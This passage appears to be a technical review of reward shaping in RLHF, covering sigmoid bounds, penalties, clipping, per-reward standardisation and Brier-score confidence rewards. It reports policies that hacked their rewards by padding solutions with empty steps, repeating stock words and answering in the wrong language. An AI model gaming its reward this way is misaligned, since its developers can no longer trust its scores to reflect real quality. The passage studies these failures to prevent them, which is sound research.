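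Capping the score removes the order among the top responses, whether that order was right or wrong. Suppose, in an artificial case, that every response in the better half gets the same score of 0.5 and the rest keep their original scores. At β = 0.05, the cap raises the win rate from 55 to 72 per cent if the original order in the better half was reversed, and lowers it from 95 to 72 per cent if the order was right. If the order is right on some prompts and reversed on the others, the cap raises the average win rate only when the order is right on fewer than about 43 per cent of prompts.

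The best use of a cap therefore depends on how reliable the highest scores are. The experiments in Preference As Reward support flattening them, because that reward model's predictions became unreliable above about 0.8. Zhang and colleagues instead add information about the top responses. Their initial rubrics, which GPT-4.1 wrote from the prompt alone, matched GPT-4.1's own preference in 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3 per cent of pairs from a strong one. Ties count as errors, and excellent responses often satisfy all the same criteria, so the second figure doesn't show that the rubrics reversed the rankings.

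To break the ties, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring responses and added criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, both responses had the same score until a new criterion required them to mention urgent imaging. Repeating this with four pairs of strong responses raised accuracy on the strong model's pairs to 49.2 per cent.

The better rubrics also produced better policies. On health questions, the win rate against a stronger version of the same model was 21.7 per cent with the initial rubrics and 34.4 per cent with rubrics refined on a varied set of strong responses. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Both kinds of rubric gave rewards between 0 and 1, so the difference came from which responses they could distinguish. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics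 and judged the responses, so the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. However, scores on HealthBench also improved, from 0.300 to 0.351.

### Correcting scores during training

Another approach is to find exploits as they appear and lower their scores. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October, do this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty to a list each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the list, and the policy receives

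r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

A penalty is removed from the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it. The reward model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no cap on its score.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and evaluated it on a separate benchmark for each task.

| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward model score |
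|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

The penalties improved the best checkpoint as well as the last ones, so they did more than postpone the decline. Without them, about 60 per cent of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Some of the exploits were harmless in a single response and became a problem only when repeated across many, which a reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect.

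Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original training set of about 30,000. In each added pair, the rejected response showed one of the discovered habits. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one, and a new policy exploited it in mostly different ways. This suggests that a fixed reward model will still have errors for a policy to exploit after developers correct the known ones.

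The penalties require a model to check every response, and they can't correct an exploit until it shows up in the sampled responses. The size of the penalty matters too. With raw scores, the exploit at 12 in the earlier example would need more than 12 penalties of 0.5 to fall below the good response at 6. With sigmoid scores, a single penalty would be enough, and at β = 0.05 the ideal policy would then favour the good response by a factor of about 21,000. Bounding the score and penalising exploits could therefore work well together, because the bound keeps the exploit's lead small enough for the penalty to reverse.

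## Bounded scores and the stability of policy training

Scores on the wrong scale can disrupt policy training. Very large scores can interfere with the critic that PPO trains alongside the policy, while saturated scores differ so little between responses that the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The severity of each problem depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into advantages.

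### From a score to a policy update

A reward model scores a whole response, but PPO assigns a reward to every token. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which introduced Preference As Reward, each token's reward is its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the score. The return at a token, G, is the sum of its reward and all later rewards, with a reward k tokens ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount γ is 0.999, so the score contributes 82 per cent of its value to the return 200 tokens before the end.

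The critic predicts the return at every token, and its loss is the squared error (V − G)², where V is the prediction and G is the return. Suppose the critic predicts 2 at every token of a response that then gets a raw score of 12. Ignoring the KL penalty, the squared error at the last token is 100. At a token 200 places earlier, the return is 9.8 and the squared error is 61. If scores and predictions both lay between 0 and 1, no squared error could exceed 1.

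PPO computes advantages from the change in the critic's prediction at each token:

δ = reward + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction)

The advantage at a token is its own δ plus every later δ, each multiplied by γλ for every token of distance. With λ = 0.95, the unexpected 10 points in the example give an advantage of about 10 at the last token, 5 at 13 tokens earlier and 0.7 at 50 tokens earlier. A surprisingly high score therefore mainly reinforces the end of the response, whether or not those tokens caused the score. As the critic gets better at identifying good responses early, credit moves to the tokens that made the high score likely. If the critic cannot track large and changing scores, credit keeps going to the wrong tokens.

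The policy update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantages. PPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by 20 per cent in the intended direction. Below that limit, a larger advantage still has more influence on the update.

This version of PPO also standardises the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. That removes the overall scale of the advantages but not the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose a batch contains 16 advantages of 1, 16 of −1 and one of 10. Standardisation turns the 10 into 4.9 and shrinks the others to 0.35 and −0.66, whereas without the 10 they would have stayed at 1 and −1. The policy then learns much less from the other good responses.

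The critic's loss depends on the actual size of the scores. The researchers limit how far the critic's predictions can move in one update and cap its gradient norm at 5. This prevents very large updates, but a critic with large errors then needs more steps to correct them.

### What the variance theorem proves

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* supports its case for bounded scores with a theorem about returns. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1, then

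Var(G) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)²

The proof takes two steps. The discounts 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the return lies within that distance of zero. By Popoviciu's inequality, a quantity that stays in an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. Here w is 2/(1 − γ), so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.999, the bound is 10⁶, which allows a standard deviation of 1,000. For a 500-token response, the same argument gives a bound of about 155,000. The bound is loose because it allows for a reward close to 1 or −1 at every token. Preference As Reward gives one score between 0 and 1, at the last token, and discounting can only shrink it. The score therefore adds at most 1/4 to the variance of the return, however long the response is.

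The KL penalty also adds variance. If the penalty's part of the return has a standard deviation of k, the whole return has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 + k. The UltraFeedback experiment used a penalty coefficient of 0.005, so if the log-probability ratios had a standard deviation of 20 across responses, k would be 0.1 and the variance of the return would be at most 0.36. The ratios have no strict limit, so the theorem assumes a small enough coefficient.

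A bound this loose can't explain why the critic's loss was steadier with Preference As Reward, and the theorem doesn't compare shaped scores with unshaped ones. They can be compared directly using the slope of the sigmoid, which never exceeds 1/4. The sigmoid therefore shrinks every gap between centred scores by at least a factor of 4 and their variance by at least a factor of 16. But dividing the centred scores by 4 would also cut their variance by a factor of 16, without bounding them. The critic's squared error would fall by the same factor, even if its predictions were no better relative to the scores. A smaller and smoother loss curve may therefore partly reflect a change of units. The loss divided by the variance of the returns would be a fairer measure.

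Unlike dividing scores by a constant, bounding them limits the influence of outliers. Suppose 99 of the critic's predictions are off by 0.5 and one is off by 10. The large error accounts for 80 per cent of the total squared error, and dividing every score and prediction by 4 leaves that share unchanged. If a sigmoid reduced the ordinary errors to 0.125 and the large one to 1, the share would fall to 39 per cent.

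The source of the variance also matters. Centring alone removes the arbitrary constant C(x), which the critic would otherwise have to learn. The sigmoid also compresses the differences the policy learns from, those between responses to the same prompt. In the earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues, centring alone had no effect, which suggests that their critic could learn the differences between prompts.

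The theorem is more informative for tasks with a reward at every step. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train agents to solve puzzles and control simulated robots. After each turn, the agent's model scores how well each possible action would explain the change in the agent's surroundings. The reward is the score of the action taken minus the highest score of any other action, with the difference divided by the width of the scoring scale. Each reward lies between −1 and 1, so the sum over 20 turns can range from −20 to 20. Bounding each reward therefore lets the return vary much more than bounding a single final score does.

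### Four base models and four algorithms

A second set of experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* tests whether the benefit of Preference As Reward depends on a critic. The researchers trained four base models on about 43,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data, using PPO, GRPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C is a simpler relative of PPO that also trains a critic, but this implementation neither limits changes in token probabilities nor standardises advantages. They also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no score to shape because it learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

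The table shows each policy's win rate against its starting model on 256 test prompts, with GPT-5-nano as judge. "Shaped" means trained with Preference As Reward.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unshaped declines, shaped keeps improving | Unshaped falls to 0.40, shaped stays near 0.74 | Both stable |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unshaped falls to 0, shaped stable | Unshaped falls to 0, shaped improves slightly | Both decline slightly near the end |
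| Llama 3.1 8B | Unshaped collapses, shaped stays above 0.6 | Both stable | Unshaped falls to 0.52, shaped ends near 0.62 |
| Qwen3 4B | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Unshaped ends at 0.84, shaped at 0.81 |

Some of the unshaped runs showed reward hacking and then failed in a different way. With A2C on Gemma 2 2B, the average raw score rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 between 15,000 and 17,000 steps while the win rate fell. Over the next 4,000 steps, the raw score dropped to about 1.7. This drop points to unstable training. Reward hacking can't explain it, because a policy that exploits the reward model still gets high scores.

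This kind of collapse happened in four of the eight unshaped runs with a critic, and in none of the eight shaped ones. None of the GRPO runs collapsed, shaped or unshaped. The comparison is closest for Gemma 2 9B, where PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and number of passes through the data. Without shaping, the PPO policy's win rate fell to zero, while the GRPO policy declined only slightly.

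The pattern fits the theory that large scores destabilise the critic. The shaped runs even had a harder start in one respect, because the researchers initialised every critic as a copy of the reward model, which outputs raw scores. The critics in the shaped runs therefore had to learn a new scale first.

A relatively stronger KL penalty could produce the same pattern, as it may have on UltraFeedback. In PPO and A2C, the penalty is part of the reward, so its relative weight grows when the score shrinks. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term in the loss, and shaping barely changes its weight. Under both explanations, then, shaping should help PPO and A2C more than GRPO. Unshaped PPO runs with a larger β, or with every score divided by a constant, would help distinguish the two explanations.

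The results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the critic theory less well. The policy trained on unshaped rewards collapsed under PPO but stayed stable under A2C, which has fewer safeguards. The learning rates may explain this, since A2C's were half of PPO's for every model. Shaping also helped the Llama policy under GRPO, which has no critic to stabilise. The benefit there may have come from the sigmoid's flat top, which narrows the gap between good responses and exploits when a group also contains worse responses.

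With 256 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The unshaped Qwen policy's lead of 0.03 under GRPO is therefore too small to be evidence against shaping. The gap of 0.10 between the Llama policies is more than twice its standard error. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which can be large when training is unstable.

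To check the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of responses from the shaped PPO run on Gemma 2 2B. They put the policy's win rate at 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three-quarters of the pairs.

Stable training did not always produce the best policy. The shaped PPO policy beat DPO on Gemma 2 2B, but on Llama, DPO reached a win rate of about 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the shaped GRPO policy. On Qwen, DPO reached about 0.77, and both A2C policies had lower win rates.

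### Why GRPO responds differently

GRPO has no critic for large scores to disrupt, and it standardises the scores within each group. In practice, it adds a small constant ε to the group's standard deviation to prevent division by zero. If four responses have centred scores of 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3, a sigmoid makes the scores almost equal, but dividing by their standard deviation spreads them out again.

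| Centred score | After the sigmoid | Advantage, centred scores | Advantage, sigmoid scores | Advantage, sigmoid scores with ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 0.99966 | −1.34 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 8.1 | 0.99970 | −0.45 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 8.2 | 0.99973 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 8.3 | 0.99975 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 0.32 |

The third and fourth columns assume that ε is negligible, in which case the sigmoid has almost no effect on the policy update. The standard deviation of the four sigmoid scores is about 0.00003, so an ε of 0.0001 would cut the advantages to a quarter of their size. Rounding can have a stronger effect. Bfloat16, a number format common in model training, can't represent any value between about 0.996 and 1. If the software stored the scores in this format, all four would round to 1 and the advantages would be zero.

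Rescaling helps only if the small differences are informative. The reward model predicts that people would prefer the response with a centred score of 8.3 to the one with 8.0 only 57 per cent of the time. GRPO still produces advantages as large as it would if the four scores were spread evenly from −8 to 8.

PPO standardises advantages over a batch that mixes different prompts. If sigmoid scores differ by 0.00003 on one prompt and by 0.3 on others, the first prompt has almost no influence on the policy. Saturation therefore slows PPO training on prompts where the policy already scores far above the reference. GRPO standardises scores within each group of responses to the same prompt, so it keeps updating the policy on that prompt as long as the scores differ at all. That may be why the shaped GRPO policy for Llama still declined late in training, although less than the unshaped one.

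### When saturation stalls learning

Saturation can nearly halt training when scores are not divided by their standard deviation. The video-generation method *SHIFT* subtracts the mean score from each score but does not divide, because division would give extra weight to groups whose scores barely differ. Its reward models are classifiers trained to distinguish real videos from generated ones. A confident classifier gives generated videos very negative raw scores, which a sigmoid maps to almost zero.

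If four videos had raw scores of −8.0, −8.1, −8.2 and −8.3, applying a sigmoid would make their advantages about 3,500 times smaller. This helps to explain why training stalled with sigmoid scores. The researchers instead clipped the advantages computed from raw scores, which avoids this problem. A clip at ±1, for example, would not change these four videos' advantages, which range from −0.15 to 0.15.

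Raw scores kept the training signal strong, but a strong signal can also encourage reward hacking. *SHIFT* divides scores by a temperature, and lowering the temperature made the scores rise faster but increased reward hacking. The researchers also retrained the classifiers on newly generated videos throughout training so that the policy could not keep exploiting the same errors.

The underlying principle applies to any method that learns from raw differences in score. The policy gradient is an average over responses of

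(score − mean score) × (direction that makes the response more likely)

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of this average is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the typical length of the direction. So if the scores barely vary, the gradient is small, even if they rank every response correctly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the 2025 paper that assumes scores between −1 and 1, derives a minimum training time from a similar argument. It proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

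(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is measured between responses to the same prompt and averaged over prompts. Sigmoid scores for centred scores of 8.0 to 8.3 have a variance of about 10⁻⁹. The same gaps around the reference, with centred scores from −0.15 to 0.15, give a variance of about 0.0008. If every prompt looked like these examples, the theorem's minimum training time would be about 90 times longer for the saturated scores.

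A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores vary more. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well with one language model can work badly with another. With Preference As Reward, learning slows as the policy's responses improve and their scores move towards the flat part of the sigmoid.

Low variance in the scores therefore makes the critic's task easier but slows the policy's learning. Preference As Reward is designed to slow learning where scores are least reliable. In *SHIFT*, by contrast, the sigmoid left little difference between the scores of ordinary outputs that still needed improvement.

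### Experiments with normalising and clipping scores

Developers had tried to stabilise PPO by limiting scores well before Preference As Reward. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on about 28,000 prompts. With plain PPO, scores rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but evaluations by humans and GPT-4 showed no matching improvement in the responses. The policy's responses grew longer and fell into a few repeated patterns. This is another reason to be cautious about treating a smooth critic loss as a sign of healthy training.

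They tested several remedies. Dividing scores by a running standard deviation made little difference. They had more success when they also subtracted the running mean before dividing, then clipped the result to between −δ and δ. Setting δ = 0.3 kept training stable for a time. If the scores are normally distributed, 76 per cent fall outside this range, so most responses receive either the lowest or the highest possible reward.

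Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher scores late in training, but the responses were not reliably better. Even with δ = 0.3, the policy kept drifting from the starting model, and Zheng and colleagues expected a longer run to collapse in the same way. Clipping the advantages instead of the scores had a similar effect but was harder to tune.

Of the methods tested in the PPO-max paper, only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output, both of which restrain the policy itself, kept training stable for long. The paper recommends the KL penalty. Its final recipe, PPO-max, combines normalised and clipped scores with a KL penalty and several other safeguards, and it trained stably for 10,000 steps.

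PPO-max also trains the critic before the policy starts training. Zheng and colleagues found that this made training more stable, which supports the view that a poor critic can disrupt the policy. Whether the critic began as a copy of the reward model or of the fine-tuned language model made little difference in the end.

In the UltraFeedback experiment, by contrast, policies trained with running standardisation or running clipping collapsed. That experiment tested each method separately, whereas Zheng and colleagues standardised the scores and then clipped them, which gives the reward a range of fixed width. The KL penalty coefficient, β, also differed. It was 0.005 on UltraFeedback and 0.05 in Zheng and colleagues' test of the penalty. How far the policy can move depends on the width of the score range divided by β, so the same clipping rule can succeed with one penalty and fail with another.

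The choice of clipping limit made little difference in one experiment with GRPO. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a classifier to tell good reasoning from bad, using worked solutions and deliberately corrupted copies of them. The classifier's raw scores, taken at intervals through each solution, served as rewards. The researchers clipped these scores at different limits, then averaged them over each solution and standardised the averages within the group. The table shows how many grade-school mathematics problems a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved on the first attempt.

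| Limits on the raw scores | Problems solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% | 52–56% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% | 55–59% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% | 52–56% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% | 56–60% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% | 51–54% |
| None | 58% | 56–60% |

Results do not improve or worsen steadily as the limits widen. The tightest symmetric limits did about as well as no limits, even though clipping at 1 gives a piece of reasoning the same reward whether the classifier is 73 or 99.9 per cent confident in it. Fanconi and colleagues conclude that clipping is a secondary choice once the rest of the training recipe is stable.

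The result with limits of ±10 is clearly lower than the one without limits, since their intervals do not overlap. But ±10 is the loosest limit in the table, and the much tighter ±5 did no harm, so the limit itself is unlikely to have caused the drop. Variation between training runs is a more plausible cause.

*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar test. It trains language models to answer questions about long documents and rewards them for quoting useful passages. The method measures how hard a passage is for a second model to predict, first on its own and then with the question and document. The reward is the fraction by which the difficulty falls. It can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit, because the extra context can make a passage harder to predict.

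Clipping this reward at −1 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a long-document benchmark from 36.2 to 37.0 per cent. The gain is smaller than the 1.0-point standard deviation Yu and colleagues measured when they re-evaluated the unclipped model with different random seeds.

The gap was larger when Yu and colleagues replaced the fraction with the absolute fall in difficulty, which also has no upper limit. The score dropped to 32.4 per cent, slightly below the 32.8 per cent for a model trained without a reward for quotations. Yu and colleagues report that the model exploited the absolute measure by quoting wordy or obscure text.

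This comparison changes more than the bound, because the two measures can rank passages differently. If the document reduces one passage's difficulty from 6 to 3 and another's from 2 to 0.2, the first passage scores higher on the absolute measure (3 against 1.8), but the second scores higher on the fraction (0.9 against 0.5). In the clipping test, which isolates the bound more closely, clipping had little effect. That test used a variant of GRPO, which, like the algorithm in the experiment by Fanconi and colleagues, has no critic, so neither result shows how clipping would affect PPO, which has one.

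## Adding up several bounded scores

Developers often train a policy on several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and usually add them together. Bounding each score doesn't give the scores equal influence, and it doesn't bound the total if longer responses receive more scores. A plain sum also lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another.

### Spread as a hidden weight

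Suppose a policy is learning to call software tools. One reward is 1 for a correctly formatted response and 0 otherwise. Another runs from −3 to 3, depending on how well the call matches the right one. When the two are added, format can change the total by only 1, while correctness can change it by 6. A badly formatted response with a correctness reward of 2.5 therefore scores higher than a well-formatted one with a correctness reward of 1, because their totals are 2.5 and 2.

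Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how much each reward influences GRPO. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group of responses is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

where K is the number of rewards and σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i within the group. If half the responses have the right format and correctness is spread evenly from −3 to 3, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.73. The correlations are then 0.28 for format and 0.96 for correctness.

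A reward's range only caps its standard deviation at half the width of the range. The reward's actual weight depends on the responses, so it changes during training. Once 99 per cent of responses have the right format, the correlation for format drops to 0.06.

Rewards on similar scales can therefore still have unequal influence. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In a run where they tracked both, the readability reward consistently varied more between responses. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised average readability from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some outputs were simplified English with no Japanese, and one of these scored 0.99 for readability.

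### Multiplying the chances of success

Wang and colleagues extend their log-sigmoid score to several qualities by aiming for responses that are good on all of them, meaning that people would prefer them to the reference on each. If the judgments are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities σ(cᵢ), where cᵢ is the centred score for quality i. Its logarithm is the policy's score:

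u(x, y) = log σ(c₁) + … + log σ(cₙ)

Their example compares a balanced response with a lopsided one.

| Response | Chance of beating the reference on quality A | On quality B | Sum of centred scores | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums tie because adding centred scores multiplies the odds, and both products are 81. The log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8, at β = 1. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 156,000.

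The logarithm matters as well as the sigmoid. If a developer added the probabilities, a response with 0.99 and 0.01 would tie with one that had 0.5 on both, although their chances of being good on both qualities are 0.01 and 0.25. A score between 0 and 1 can lower a response's total by at most 1 point, which another score can make up. The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a bad enough failure on one quality outweighs any success on the others.

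The independence assumption concerns judgments of a single response to a single prompt. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across responses, for example if helpful answers tend to be riskier. The assumption fails if, for instance, people who find a given response helpful are also more likely to find it harmless. This would make little difference in the example, because whatever the dependence, the balanced response has a 0.80 to 0.90 chance of being good on both, and the lopsided one has a 0.44 to 0.45 chance. The assumption matters more when both probabilities are 0.5, since the chance of being good on both could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

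Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights and adjust the balance between qualities by changing the reference values. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its score level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using both PPO and best-of-n selection with up to 191 samples. They compared it with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum gave clearly higher win rates with both PPO and best-of-n, and its responses had more balanced scores.

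Transforming a single score can't change which response best-of-n selection picks, but transforming several scores before adding them can. The improvement in best-of-n selection therefore comes from how the scores combine. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for the gains in PPO at low KL divergence, where reward hacking was rare. At high divergence, the policies trained on raw sums got worse, and the gap widened. The test somewhat favours the log-sigmoid sum because it counts only responses that do well on both qualities, which the method is designed to produce.

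### Standardising each reward separately

A simpler way to remove the hidden weights is to standardise each reward within the group before adding. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. The next table applies both methods to four responses in the tool-calling example.

| Format | Correctness | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards standardised first |
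|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| 1 | −3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

Adding the rewards before standardising them makes both well-formatted responses less likely. Standardising each reward first gives format as much influence as correctness, so a well-formatted but mostly wrong call gets a larger advantage than a perfect call in the wrong format. The developer may not want equal influence either, and Ichihara and colleagues suggest adding explicit weights when some goals matter more.

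In their translation experiment, GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's translations with the base model's.

| Base model | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | Win rate, separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

The two rewards alone don't easily explain the Qwen result, because the policy's accuracy score was the same as the base model's and its readability score rose by only 0.01.

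Much of the benefit for Llama seems to come from blocking one exploit, which is answering in the wrong language. On translation into Chinese, 69 per cent of the GRPO policy's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6 per cent under separate standardisation. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language cut the GRPO figure to 1 per cent and brought its win rate to 71.5 per cent, close to the 74.0 per cent for separate standardisation with the same penalty. Ichihara and colleagues also tried standardising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation measured in advance. This worked almost as well, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group.

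Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same separate standardisation in *GDPO*, then standardise the sum over the whole batch so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. They point out that ordinary GRPO loses information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. GRPO gives the responses the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Separate standardisation makes the advantages twice as large when the totals are 0 and 2, because one response is better on both rewards.

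The method proposed by Liu and colleagues still loses some information. They give the example of three responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other. They expect their method to give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the two sets of standardised rewards cancel exactly.

For tool calling, they used the two reward ranges described above and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method.

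| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate standardisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The total failure on format in the third row may come from differences between groups. When every response in a group has the same correctness reward, only format varies. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages from format similar in size to those from correctness in other groups. Without the division, they stay small by comparison.

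Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. Standardising the two rewards separately produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one.

The two mathematics rewards had equal ranges, but the length reward was easier to earn, so policies reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Cutting the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. In GRPO, the weight has no effect when every answer to a prompt is wrong, because only the length reward then varies within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

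Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with separate standardisation, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Like the log-sigmoid sum, this rule stops high scores on other rewards from making up for wrong answers.

Standardising each score separately would undo part of the log-sigmoid sum's effect, because a quality on which every response is already far above the reference would regain as much influence as one that still needed improvement.

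### Step scores that add up without limit

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is correct. Each score lies between 0 and 1, but their sum grows with the number of steps. Twenty steps that each score 0.9 add up to 18, and ten more steps with the same score raise the total to 27, even if they contribute nothing to the solution.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw policies exploit this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics with PPO, adding the step scores to a reward for the correct final answer. The policy learned to write many short, empty steps, such as "Solve.", and eventually steps containing only a word or an emoji. One solution received a total reward of 146.42. In the main training setup, a correct answer was worth 5, so six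 empty steps scoring 0.9 each would earn more than solving the problem.

Their first remedy, Clip, sets a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0)

Steps above the threshold then add nothing to the total, and steps below it reduce the total. With η = 0.8, a step scoring 0.9 adds 0 and one scoring 0.3 subtracts 0.5. Extra steps can't raise the total, but many weak steps can still lower it without limit.

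The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The final step gets 0, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it, and the step before it gets its full score. If the first four steps of a five-step solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the five rewards are 0.1, 0.5, −0.4, 0.7 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the other scores cancel. In the same way, the rewards from the third step onwards add up to 0.3, the third step's score. The policy can still learn which steps are good, but it gains nothing by adding more steps later.

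The next table gives the resulting accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the policy always picks the most likely token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| With raw step scores | 11.2% |
| With standardised step scores | 12.4% |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

The result for raw step scores was measured after one pass through the data, and the other results after five. With standardised step scores, accuracy reached 29.7 per cent after two passes and then collapsed. Clip and Delta prevented this collapse, but using both improved accuracy by only 0.9 points over the plain correctness reward.

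*ProRL* (2026), which trains systems to recommend sequences of items, proves that a version of the length problem occurs for a policy that stops with the same probability after every step. If the average reward per step is positive, training drives that probability towards zero, and sequences grow to the maximum length regardless of their quality. *ProRL* therefore centres the step rewards so that they average zero.

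*Stop Summation* (2025) scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead of summing the step scores. If the step scores are between 0 and 1, the minimum is too, and extra steps can lower it but never raise it. The paper still reports reward hacking, including high scores for responses with no real steps. One run with doubled step rewards collapsed at training step 365.

### Rewarding honest confidence

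A reward for correct answers can encourage guessing, because a confident wrong answer earns no less than an admission of uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. They subtract a penalty called the Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

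R = a − (q − a)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected penalty is smallest when q = p, so honest confidence earns the most. The expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = p²

This rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues prove a more general result for rewards of the form λa − S(q, a), where S is a penalty and λ is the reward for a correct answer. The penalty must be proper, which means that honest confidence minimises its expected value. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with p at the rate

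λ − (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0))

Better answers therefore always receive at least as much reward as worse ones if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) never exceeds λ. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest value that works.

The logarithmic penalty, −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper. But when confidence is honest (q = p), the difference between the two penalties is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ is enough. The table gives expected rewards for honest confidence when a correct answer is worth 1.

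| Chance of being correct | Brier penalty | Brier penalty, doubled | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
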